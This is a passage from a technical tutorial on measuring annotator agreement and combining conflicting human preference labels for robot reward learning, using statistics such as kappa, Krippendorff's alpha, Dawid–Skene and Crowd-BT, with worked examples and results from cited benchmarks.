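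If answers are independent and the researchers repeat both arrangements equally often, a gap of seven points between the two kinds of repeat means that moving an image to the other side typically changes its chance of being chosen by about 26 percentage points. This is because the gap equals $(p_L - p_R)^2$, where $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the chances of choosing the image when it is on the left and on the right. People may also remember a striking clip and repeat their answer from memory, so researchers should leave time or show many other pairs between repeats.

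### Circular choices

An annotator's choices are circular if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three two-way choices can form eight patterns, and two of these are circular, one in each direction. Someone who answers at random will therefore make circular choices a quarter of the time.

Now suppose that an annotator really ranks A above B above C, but slips on each pair with probability $e$. Her answers are circular if she gets only the A–C pair wrong, or if she gets both of the other pairs wrong and A–C right:

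$$(1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

| Slip rate | Contradicts a repeated pair | Circular on three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 50% (random) | 50% | 25% |

One set of three pairs is almost useless for judging consistency, because even someone clicking at random avoids a circle three times out of four. Over 20 separate sets, or 60 answers, a random clicker produces five circles on average, compared with about two for someone who slips 10% of the time. Using the same 60 answers to ask 30 pairs twice would separate these two annotators better, with an average of 15 contradictions against about five. In a circularity test, however, every answer concerns a new pair, so annotators cannot rely on memory and all the answers add training data.

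Comparing every pair in a small group allows these tests without extra comparisons. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video of simulated worlds, compares four systems in every combination. Each test case needs six comparisons, which cover four sets of three systems. An annotator who judges all six at random produces on average one circle per case, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

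If slips are the only cause, circles should be half as common as contradictions. An annotator who produces many circles but rarely contradicts herself is probably weighing several qualities. Suppose three toast rollouts rank A, B, C on speed, B, C, A on hygiene, and C, A, B on neatness. An annotator who chooses whichever rollout wins on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A every time. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent her choices because it gives each rollout a single score. Its best fit gives all three rollouts the same score.

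In this test, a researcher should count only circles made up entirely of clear preferences, because ties can create a circle even when the annotator has followed the instructions correctly. For example, Yuan and colleagues' rule for simulated cars allowed "equal" when speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. Under that rule, a car at 10.00 metres per second ties with one at 10.15, which ties with one at 10.30, but the car at 10.30 beats the one at 10.00.

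### Noise or personal preference

*RobotEQ 3.0* treats differences between people as personal preference and changes within one person's answers as noise. For each scenario, ten participants looked at five possible robot actions and selected one or more that they preferred. The 20 repeated scenarios were the same for everyone and carried no mark. A participant's consistency is the share of her individual decisions, to select an action or leave it, that stayed the same:

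$$C_u = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{20}\sum_{k=1}^{K_j} \mathbf{1}\left[y^{(1)}_{u,j,k} = y^{(2)}_{u,j,k}\right]}{\sum_{j=1}^{20} K_j}$$

Here $K_j$ is the number of actions in scenario $j$, and $y$ is 1 if participant $u$ selected action $k$ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark weights each participant by $C_u$ when it averages a model's results over people. It leaves individual answers unchanged, and an unusual taste does not lower a participant's weight if she expresses it consistently.

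Weighting participants by $C_u$ reduces the influence of inconsistent participants only mildly because $C_u$ does not correct for chance. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average, or about 45%. Someone who selects actions at random at that rate makes the same decision twice with probability $0.448^2 + 0.552^2$, or about 51%. If the other nine participants were perfectly consistent, this person would still supply about 5% of the total weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. Someone who selects the first two listed actions in every scenario without reading them would get full weight. Shuffling the actions between rounds would reveal this behavior, but *RobotEQ 3.0* kept the candidate actions unchanged.

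On the benchmark, models also predicted a participant's choices better after seeing 20 of their answers. This suggests that each person's choices follow stable patterns, though part of the improvement may come from the models learning how many actions each person tends to select.

For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in situations at home, and repeated one scenario for each person. People preferred the same action both times in 43 cases and a different one in 56, and one record was unavailable. Random choice among the available actions would match about 10% of the time, so the answers were far from random. But the most popular action in a scenario received 51.5% of first choices on average, so the crowd's favourite may predict a person's second answer about as well as her own first answer does. Some of the differences between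 people in such data are therefore probably momentary. Xu and colleagues did not exclude anyone over the repeated question, because a single repeat cannot distinguish inattention from a changing preference.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same answer. With more than two annotators, a researcher can average this share over every combination of two annotators, or report unanimity, the share of pairs on which all annotators give the same answer. Unanimity falls as the number of annotators grows, so it is not directly comparable between studies with different numbers of annotators.

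Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement between two annotators for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\, p_{2k}$$

Here $p_o$ is the two raters' raw agreement, and $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of answers in which each of them chose option $k$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa suits two people who have judged all the same items, as in *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), where two researchers each coded the same 100 videos.

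Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more annotators. If each pair of videos receives $n$ answers and $n_{ik}$ of those for pair $i$ choose option $k$, then

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar P - \sum_k p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of $P_i$ over all pairs, and $p_k$ is the share of all answers that choose option $k$. The same people need not judge every pair, but the standard formula requires the same number of answers for each.

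Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement within pairs to disagreement across the whole dataset:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j} \delta(a_{ui}, a_{uj})$$

Here $m_u$ is the number of answers $a_{ui}$ to pair $u$, $N$ is the total number of answers to pairs that have at least two answers, and $\delta$ is the distance between two answers. $D_e$ is the average distance between any two of the $N$ answers, whichever pairs they belong to. Because $m_u$ can vary, alpha can be computed even when some answers are missing.

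| Measure | Annotators | Missing answers | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any number | Uses the pairs that two people share | A third answer |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Uses the pairs that both judged | A third answer |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number | Needs equal numbers of answers | A third answer |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Allowed | Can count as halfway between the sides |

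Krippendorff's alpha is the best default for crowd data with ties. "Left" can be coded as −1, "tie" as 0 and "right" as 1, with $\delta$ as the squared difference and "can't tell" treated as a missing answer. Suppose two annotators agree on eight of ten pairs, four times on "left" and four times on "right". If one says "left" and the other "tie" on the last two pairs, alpha is 0.89. If one says "left" and the other "right", alpha falls to 0.62, although raw agreement is 80% in both cases.

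Papers describe these numbers in different words. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of automatic emergency braking, calls an alpha from 0.67 to 0.80 acceptable and anything higher strong. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied preferences between texts, calls 0.25 fair and notes that it is in the usual range for subjective tasks. A reader learns more from the number itself, along with the answer options and the mix of pairs, than from the label.

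### When one answer dominates

Suppose two annotators compare a new policy with an old one on 100 pairs. Both prefer the new policy on 88 pairs and the old one on 2. They disagree on the other 10, with each of them choosing the new policy on five. Raw agreement is 90%. But each annotator chose the new policy 93% of the time, so chance agreement is $0.93^2 + 0.07^2$, or 87%, and kappa is only

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.23$$

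The low kappa means the annotators rarely agree on which pairs are exceptions. At least one of them preferred the old policy on 12 pairs, and they agreed on two of those.

The same answers produce a very different kappa if the researcher records them as "left" and "right". If software has placed the new policy on each side equally often, each annotator clicks left about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is 0.80. The left–right version is fairer for checking whether annotators watched the videos, because people who cannot see the policies' names cannot agree by always clicking "new". The policy version is the right one if the study depends on finding cases where the old policy does better. Randomizing the sides does not help if nearly every answer is "tie", because ties then dominate both versions.

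In *VABench* (2026), three annotators marked whether vision-language models controlling a simulated robot showed behaviours such as finding the target. Across all behaviours, the annotators were unanimous on 95.7% of labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.942. On one behaviour, which nearly every attempt showed, they were unanimous on 97.41% of labels, but kappa was only 0.723.

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that falls less when one answer dominates. For two options, it estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of answers that choose one of them. In the example with two policies, chance agreement falls to 13% and AC1 is 0.89. Since the choice of statistic can change a result from 0.23 to 0.89, researchers should choose the statistic before seeing the answers and publish the raw counts.

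### Three annotators in R2S-Eval

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on whole robot rollouts. The same three people judged 200 pairs from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 200 from a simulation matched to the team's own two-armed robot. The judges did not know which policies they were watching, and each policy could appear on either side. They had to choose A or B, with no option for a tie. The instructions listed motion smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, but did not rank them.

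All three annotators agreed on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the others. When they did not all agree, the vote was two to one, and one of the three possible pairings of annotators still matched. If $U$ is the share of unanimous pairs, average pairwise agreement is

$$U + \frac{1-U}{3}$$

For LIBERO, pairwise agreement is 0.785 + 0.072, or 85.7%. If annotators chose A and B about equally often, as random placement should ensure, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.857 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.71. In the other setting, pairwise agreement is 86.7% and kappa is about 0.73. With only 200 pairs, the 95% interval for LIBERO's unanimity rate runs from about 72% to 84%, so the two settings are not measurably different.

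Very different behaviour could produce the same 78.5% rate of unanimous answers. Each annotator might have about an 8% chance of making a mistake on every pair. Or all three might agree on 71% of the pairs and guess on the other 29%, since three guesses are unanimous a quarter of the time. Clearer instructions or more answers per pair could reduce mistakes. If the annotators were guessing because two rollouts were equally good, a tie button would help more.

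Agreement also depends on the kinds of pairs being compared. Each set of 200 contained 66 pairs in which both robots succeeded, 67 in which both failed, and 67 in which only one succeeded. The last kind should usually be easiest to judge, because finishing the task is an obvious advantage. In the simulation of the team's own robot, the annotators were unanimous on 160 pairs. If those included all 67 pairs in which only one robot succeeded, the annotators were unanimous on only 93 of the other 133, or 70%.

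Under that assumption, the same annotators would seem more or less reliable depending on which policies they compared. The table uses the policies' average success rates in that simulation and treats the two rollouts' outcomes as independent.

| Policies compared | Success rates | Success-failure pairs | Unanimous | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA and SmolVLA | 64.9%, 1.6% | 64% | 89% | 0.86 |
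| X-VLA and π0.5 | 64.9%, 64.5% | 46% | 84% | 0.78 |
| OpenVLA and Nora-Long | 5.3%, 3.7% | 9% | 73% | 0.63 |

The real differences are probably smaller. The unranked instructions let annotators prefer a smooth failure to a jerky success, so they may have disagreed on some success-failure pairs. Also, not every pair with matching outcomes is hard to judge. In one example from Wang and colleagues, both robots fail to take a block out of a box, but one reaches in and tries to move the block while the other only trembles. If both had only trembled, an annotator would have had little basis for a preference.

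Other studies also found that agreement depends on difficulty. Two annotators independently checked each of the 914 clips in *RoboGaze* for failures. Their kappa on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. In *WorldMark* (2026), forty people compared generated videos on ten qualities, and their preferences matched the automatic scores less often on qualities with more ties.

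Researchers should report agreement separately for success-success, failure-failure and success-failure pairs, along with the number of each. Readers could then estimate agreement for a study with a different mix of pairs. High overall agreement that comes mainly from success-failure pairs is weak support for a ranking of two policies that both usually succeed.

### "Humanness" in AlignDiff

For *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) hired 100 crowdworkers to compare three-second clips of simulated robots. For a two-legged walking robot, the workers compared speed, torso height, stride length, leg preference and "humanness", or how closely its movement resembled a person's. They could answer "equal" for any quality. Each worker labelled 120 pairs, which gave 4,000 pairs for each of the three robots.

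No two workers saw the same pair, so the main data could not show how often workers agreed. If one worker calls robot A more humanlike than B, and another calls C more humanlike than D, their answers neither match nor conflict. *Tracing How Annotators Think* met the same problem with an earlier text dataset that had one annotator per item. The study's own annotators matched the original labels 59% of the time, but the researchers could not say how often the original annotators would have agreed with each other.

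Dong and colleagues measured agreement afterwards by having three of the workers return and judge the same 100 randomly chosen pairs. They also compared the main crowd's answers on speed and height with measurements from the simulator.

| Quality | All three agree | All three agree, without "equal" answers | Crowd matches simulator | Crowd matches simulator, without "equal" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
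| Speed | 84% | 99% | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% | 84.3% | 98.2% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% | – | – |
| Leg preference | 79% | 97% | – | – |
| Humanness | 72% | 86% | – | – |

Most disagreements about speed were about whether the difference was large enough to count. Once Dong and colleagues left out "equal" answers, the three workers almost always named the same robot as faster, but they still disagreed on 14% of the remaining humanness comparisons. The researchers attribute this to humanness being abstract and people having different standards for it. They told workers to mark down robots that fell or shook, but did not say how to compare, for example, a stiff walk with a limp.

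The evidence is limited. With 100 pairs, the 95% intervals are about 63% to 80% for humanness and 76% to 90% for speed, so they overlap slightly. The three people who chose to return may also have been more careful than the rest. By 2026, several benchmarks were designed to have multiple annotators judge the same items, including *RoboGaze* with two per clip and *MultiWorldBench* with three per comparison.

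### Planning overlap

A researcher can measure agreement without collecting several answers for every pair. Suppose she can pay 100 workers to give 40 answers each, or 4,000 in total. If 200 randomly chosen pairs receive three answers and the rest receive one, she still covers 3,600 different pairs, 10% fewer than if every pair received one answer. If all three answers agree on about 80% of the shared pairs, she can estimate the rate of unanimous agreement to within about 6 percentage points.

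This plan measures the crowd as a whole. Each worker answers only about six of the shared pairs, too few to identify a worker who often disagrees with the others. To compare individuals, the researcher could give everyone the same ten pairs, but that uses 1,000 answers and leaves about 3,000 different pairs. This makes sense if she needs to vet the workers, and if some of the ten pairs have known answers, she can also use them to test accuracy.

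A researcher should spread the pairs shared among annotators through the session and mix them with ordinary ones, so that fatigue affects both alike. A random sample may contain few close pairs, so she can include more of them, measure agreement separately for each kind of pair, and weight the results by each kind's share of the full data. If a third of the shared pairs are success-failure pairs but only a tenth of the full data are, those pairs should count for a tenth of the overall figure.

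The data file should have one row per answer, listing the annotator, the pair, each video's side, the answer and the time. *VABench* recorded how many of its three annotators marked each behaviour as present. These counts are enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa, but not to tell whether two particular annotators tend to agree. *WorldMark* recorded how often each of its forty annotators agreed with the automatic scores, but not which answer belonged to which pair, so its researchers could not calculate Fleiss' kappa.

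### Does high agreement mean correct answers?

If each pair has one right answer, disagreement means that at least one annotator is wrong. In *R2S-Eval*, the three annotators disagreed on 43 LIBERO pairs, so at least 43 of their 600 answers were wrong and their average accuracy was at most 93%. Agreement doesn't set a useful minimum for accuracy, because all three could have been wrong on the 157 unanimous pairs. The same figures would imply accuracy of about 92% only if the annotators' errors were independent and they were right more often than not.

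Annotators' errors are correlated if a camera angle misleads all of them in the same way. Suppose three annotators watch 100 pairs of rollouts in which a robot puts toast on a plate, filmed from the front. In 15 pairs, the rollout that looks better is actually worse because its toast is touching the table behind the plate, out of the camera's view. Each annotator chooses the better-looking rollout 95% of the time and the other one by mistake 5% of the time.

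| View | Average accuracy | Unanimous | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three see only the front | 81.5% | 86% | 0.81 |
| All three also see the back | 95% | 86% | 0.81 |
| One of the three also sees the back | 86% | 74% | 0.65 |

Agreement is the same in the first two rows, although the annotators make nearly four times as many mistakes when they see only the front. Showing one of the three annotators the back makes the answers more accurate on average but lowers kappa, because she disagrees with the two who cannot see the problem.

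A poor view can also reduce agreement. In *Improving AEBS Validation*, three people judged emergency braking from top-down replays, without a driver's view. The researchers suggest the limited view as one reason for the raters' moderate disagreement. People may guess differently when a view lacks something important, but if it looks complete and is misleading, they tend to make the same mistake and agreement stays high.

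Shared information can have a similar effect. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored the quality of robot attempts from 1 to 10. The experts' rankings matched closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers had told all of them whether each attempt succeeded. If everyone gives successes high scores and failures low ones, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which success was cleanest. Calculating it separately for successes and failures would show how much of the agreement came from the outcome.

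A shared misreading has the same effect as a misleading camera. Raters can form one by skimming the instruction, as Ana and Ben did, or pick it up from training, as could have happened in *RoboJudge*'s practice rounds.

Dong and colleagues' results give some reason to trust agreement. The returning workers agreed closely on speed and height once "equal" answers were left out, and the main crowd's answers on those two qualities matched the simulator 97% to 98% of the time. But both qualities are easy to see, and the simulator could have supplied the answers without annotators. Dong and colleagues had no measurement to compare with the answers on humanness, the quality that most needed human judgment.

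A researcher can look for shared errors by rechecking a random sample of the pairs on which all annotators agreed. For robot videos, she can show new annotators footage from a second camera, or check the videos against contact sensor data or the simulator's records. To test whether annotators misread the instruction, she can give half of a new group a reworded version with the same meaning. If people agree well within each half but poorly between the halves, the wording is probably affecting their answers.

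## Combining conflicting judgments

When annotators disagree about a pair of robot behaviors, researchers can count votes, give accurate annotators more weight, or train the reward model on every answer with a formula that allows for mistakes. All of these methods treat disagreement as error. That is reasonable for factual questions, such as whether the toast touched the table, but less so for questions of preference, such as which robot people would rather have at home.

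### Majority votes and weighted votes

Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two rollouts 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If annotators err independently, a majority vote among three who are each right 80% of the time cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Voting works less well when annotators differ in skill. If Dev is right 90% of the time and Eva and Finn are each right 60% of the time, all three are right on 32.4% of pairs, Dev and exactly one of the others on 43.2%, and Eva and Finn without Dev on 3.6%. The majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the researcher would do better to use Dev's answers alone.

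A weighted vote fixes this. Let $x_i$ be +1 if annotator $i$ chooses rollout A and −1 if she chooses B, and let $p_i$ be her accuracy. If A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone answers, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \text{ is better})}{P(B \text{ is better})} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{x_i}$$

Each vote for A multiplies the odds by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each vote for B divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, in which each annotator's weight is the log-odds of her being right:

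$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −1.39 |

Dev's vote now outweighs Eva's and Finn's together, so the result is right 90% of the time. Six annotators who are each right 60% of the time would have to agree on a different answer to overrule him.

The sum also shows how sure the researcher can be. If Dev chooses A and the others choose B, the odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or an 80% probability. She can train on that probability by encoding the answer as (0.8, 0.2), just as she encodes a tie as (0.5, 0.5).

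An annotator who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B. Ana, who always chose the faster robot in the toast example, was right 20% of the time. Reversing her answers makes them right on the eight pairs where the faster rollout ruins the toast, but wrong on the two where the faster rollout is better.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

The weights depend on the annotators' accuracies, which the researcher rarely knows well. An annotator who gets 18 of 20 pairs with known answers right may have a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%, and so a weight from 0.8 to 3.5.

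Agreement between annotators can supply the missing information. Let $s_i = 2p_i - 1$ be an annotator's edge over guessing, which is 0.8 for Dev and 0.2 for Eva and Finn. If two annotators make independent mistakes and agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of pairs, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = s_i s_j$$

Dev agrees with each of Eva and Finn on 58% of pairs, while Eva and Finn agree with each other on 52%. A researcher can calculate from these three figures alone that $s_{\text{Dev}}^2 = (0.16 \times 0.16)/0.04 = 0.64$, so Dev's edge is 0.8 and his accuracy is 90%.

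The square root could also be −0.8. Dev would then be right 10% of the time and the others 40%, but their agreement rates would be the same. Every method that relies on agreement alone must therefore assume that annotators are, on the whole, better than chance. Small edges are also hard to measure. With 1,000 shared pairs, chance can move Eva and Finn's 52% agreement rate by about three points either way.

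Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the general problem for errors in patient records, where nobody had the true answer. For preference judgments, the procedure is:

1. Guess the right answer to every pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy by comparing her answers with these guesses.
3. Use the estimated accuracies to calculate the probability of each answer being right, as in the weighted vote.
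4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each answer by its probability, until the estimates stop changing.

Software such as the `DawidSkene` class in Toloka's Crowd-Kit library alternates between the same two calculations, but instead of a single accuracy for each annotator, it estimates the probability that they give each response for each true answer. These probabilities can reveal that an annotator chooses "left" too often or overuses "tie".

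If Dev, Eva and Finn judge enough pairs for chance to average out, their estimated accuracies, measured against the majority vote, are 82%, 76% and 76%. When Eva and Finn oppose Dev, his estimated chance of being right is 31% in the first round. It rises to 51% by the sixth, and after many more rounds the accuracy estimates settle at the true 90%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can settle on a poor solution if the starting guesses are bad enough.

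### Pairs that only one person has judged

Dawid and Skene's procedure needs several answers to the same pair. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, removed this requirement with Crowd-BT, which adds one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \eta_k\,\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} + (1-\eta_k)\,\frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

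Here $r_i$ is the score of item $i$, and $\eta_k$ is the probability that annotator $k$ reports the true preference. If $\eta_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If $\eta_k$ is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so the annotator's answers have no effect. If $\eta_k$ is 0, the annotator's answers count in reverse. The software starts with every $\eta_k$ set to 1, then alternates between fitting the scores with the $\eta_k$ fixed and fitting the $\eta_k$ with the scores fixed.

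Crowd-BT can check an annotator's judgment of a pair that nobody else judged, because the same items appear in other pairs. If the rest of the crowd prefers A to B and B to C, Crowd-BT lowers its estimate of the reliability of an annotator who prefers C to A.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 12,728 answers from 624 real crowdworkers, who compared 491 texts by reading difficulty. At its best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of text pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model gave 67.0% at best and was the worst method at every setting. Voting discards information the model could have used, because a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split produce the same label.

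The gain of 1.6 points is small, probably because these workers were already good. In simulations with scripted annotators, the benefit grew as the annotators became less accurate. When their average accuracy was 67%, Crowd-BT scored 86.9% and the ordinary model scored 80.0%. When it was 50%, with good annotators cancelling out bad ones, Crowd-BT scored 84.9% and the ordinary model scored 54.2%.

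When annotators' average accuracy fell to 33%, Crowd-BT scored only 10.9% because it had learned the ranking backwards. Its score rose to 89.7% when it started from each annotator's results on five known-answer questions. Five questions are far too few to estimate one annotator's accuracy, but across a crowd they are enough to show whether the answers tend to be right or reversed.

Robot segments often appear in only one pair, so the items don't link annotators as the texts did. A shared reward model can do so instead, because it scores similar segments similarly. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train such a model together with a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each annotator:

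$$P(k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (R_A - R_B)}}$$

A positive trust value keeps an annotator's answers, a value near zero gives them little weight, and a negative value reverses them. No two annotators in the policy experiments judged the same pair. All the annotators were scripted, and in the main tests three out of four followed the true reward while the fourth usually preferred the worse segment.

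The resulting policy succeeded about 85% of the time on a task in which a simulated arm sweeps an object into a hole. The success rate of PEBBLE, a widely used training algorithm from 2021 that treats all annotators alike, stayed near zero. RIME, a 2024 method that looks for suspicious individual answers, succeeded about half as often as the new method.

A crowdworker who mixed up the two answer buttons would behave like the reversed annotator, but a merely careless one would not. When the fourth annotator answered at random, the methods' results were much closer. The method also needs a reliable majority. In tests with ten scripted annotators and no robot, it learned the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, did no better than chance when the numbers were equal, and learned the reverse when the reliable ones were outnumbered.

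### The spectral method in Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate reliability in a single calculation, with no starting guesses and no settings to tune. Their method builds a table of how every two annotators' answers vary together. With answers coded as +1 and −1, and each answer correct equally often, the entry for annotators $i$ and $j$ should be about $s_i s_j$, the product of their edges over guessing. The table's leading eigenvector is the list of numbers whose products come closest to reproducing it, so it approximates everyone's edge at once. The numbers in this list, $\hat v_i$, then serve as voting weights:

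$$\hat y = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i \hat v_i x_i\right)$$

For Dev, Eva and Finn, the ideal list is proportional to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 (ignoring the entries that compare an annotator with herself, which don't fit the pattern), so Dev again outvotes the other two. These weights are close to the log-odds weights for annotators whose accuracy is near 50% but too low for very accurate ones.

Chhan and colleagues used only scripted annotators, most of which were wrong on 15% to 40% of pairs. They generated 100 random crowds for each crowd size (7, 11 and 15). The spectral vote was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points, and it nearly always beat the best individual annotator. Its advantage over the majority vote grew with the spread in annotators' error rates, which is expected because log-odds weights give equally accurate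 annotators equal votes.

They then trained policies for three simulated walking and running robots. The spectral vote produced better policies than the majority vote on all three tasks when they used a crowd chosen because the spectral vote was about four points more accurate. On two of the tasks, its policies nearly matched those trained on perfect answers. The policies differed less with a crowd chosen because the two votes were about equally accurate. The researchers tested only one crowd of each type, and each comparison averaged six of ten training runs after they dropped the two best and two worst.

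This method requires every annotator to judge every pair, so 15 annotators give 15 answers per pair. The experiments don't show whether collecting one answer per pair on 15 times as many pairs would have trained a better policy.

### When annotators share their mistakes

All these estimates assume conditional independence. Once the right answer to a pair is fixed, one annotator's answer must carry no further information about another's:

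$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid y) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the right answer. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Clasification Predictions*, which generalises the spectral method, calls this a strong assumption that may fail in practice.

Copied answers can defeat both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's procedure. Suppose Gia and Hal are each right 80% of the time, and a third worker, who is right 60% of the time, submits identical answers from three accounts. The three accounts win every majority vote, so the result is 60% accurate. If the researcher then runs Dawid and Skene's procedure starting from that vote, it estimates the accounts' accuracy at 100%, because they match the vote on every pair, and Gia's and Hal's at 56%. The next round leaves these estimates unchanged. A majority vote that counted the three accounts as one person would have been 83%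 accurate.

This can happen even when nobody cheats. Ana and Ben misread the toast instruction in the same way and gave identical answers, only 20% of which were correct. Chloe was correct on 80% and agreed with them on 40%. The procedure would rate Ana and Ben as 100% accurate and Chloe as 40% accurate, then count Chloe's answers in reverse.

Uneven difficulty also violates the assumption. If three annotators are always right on the same 60% of pairs and guess on the rest, each is 80% accurate, as in the opening example. But their majority vote is right only half the time on the pairs they guess, so its overall accuracy is 80% instead of 89.6%, and adding annotators would not raise it.

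A few known-answer questions can expose shared mistakes. Two independent annotators who are each right 60% of the time should agree on 52% of two-way questions, and two who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68%. Accounts that score about 60% on the known questions but agree with each other on nearly everything are either copying or making the same mistakes. Chhan and colleagues cite a proof that the spectral method withstands a small group coordinating its answers, but the proof does not cover a group as large as three accounts out of five.

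### Keeping every label

A researcher can also train on all the answers and build the expected mistakes into the formula. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. If $P$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, their probability is $0.9P + 0.05$. Crowd-BT gives the same expression when $\eta_k$ is 0.95 for everyone, so the 2017 formula is Crowd-BT with equally careful annotators. It cannot identify a bad annotator, but it needs no repeated pairs and no record of who answered what.

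Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, instead limited how far odd answers can pull the reward model. Their model first converts each observation and action into a probability distribution over a small set of numbers, then calculates the reward from a sample of those numbers. The training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_s + \phi\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

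where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the usual penalty for mispredicting an answer, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how far the distribution strays from a fixed bell curve. A large $\phi$ makes the model keep less detail about each input and narrows the range of its rewards. Several such models then score each moment, and those furthest from the bell curve get the most weight because they have the most to say about that input.

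For each task, 100 scripted annotators supplied the answers. On a simulated walking task, PEBBLE scored about 1,000 with perfect answers and about half that with the imperfect crowd's answers. With the same imperfect crowd, the new method almost matched PEBBLE's score with perfect answers. On a running task, increasing $\phi$ from 1 to 10 to 100 raised the score from around 200 to 400 to nearly 600. The researchers found this surprising because such a strong constraint would normally stop a model from learning from its labels.

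The "diverse preferences" in the paper's title are mostly differences in how annotators err. The scripted annotators all judged clips by the same true reward, but they differed in how often they made mistakes, how much they favoured the end of a clip, and how readily they called a tie. The experiments therefore support using the method with careless annotators, but not with annotators who want different things.

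### Choosing what to ask and whom

Researchers can use rough estimates of reliability to decide who should answer which question. Chen and colleagues chose the pair and the annotator together, based on how much the answer was likely to improve the model's estimates of the items or the annotator. In simulation, choosing questions only to learn about the items worked well at first but later made the ranking worse, because many questions went to bad annotators whom the software had never tested. On the real reading data, the full method reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the answers.

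*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimates annotators' reliability and selects which questions to ask them while training a policy that also receives an ordinary reward. After each attempt, the software asks annotators whether the actions whose merit is most uncertain were right or wrong. An annotator with accuracy $C$ who marks an action right $\Delta$ more times than wrong multiplies the odds in its favour by $(C/(1-C))^\Delta$, which is equivalent to the log-odds weighting described earlier.

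The four annotators were scripted, with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%. Asking them about uncertain actions worked better than asking about random ones in three of four versions of a game about crossing a frozen lake, most clearly when the player had to pass through narrow gates. The choice of questions made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range for 60.6% of training without feedback, 80.4% with questions about random actions and 88.6% with questions about uncertain ones.

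These problems are small enough for software to list every situation, and the annotators judged single actions rather than videos. The result may carry over to robot tasks with a bottleneck, such as having to grasp the spatula before scooping up the toast.

The evidence for combining robot judgments comes almost entirely from scripts:

| Study | Annotators | Answers per pair or action | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
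| Christiano and colleagues | People | Usually one | Simulated robots, Atari games |
| Chen and colleagues, main data | 624 people | Varied | Reading difficulty |
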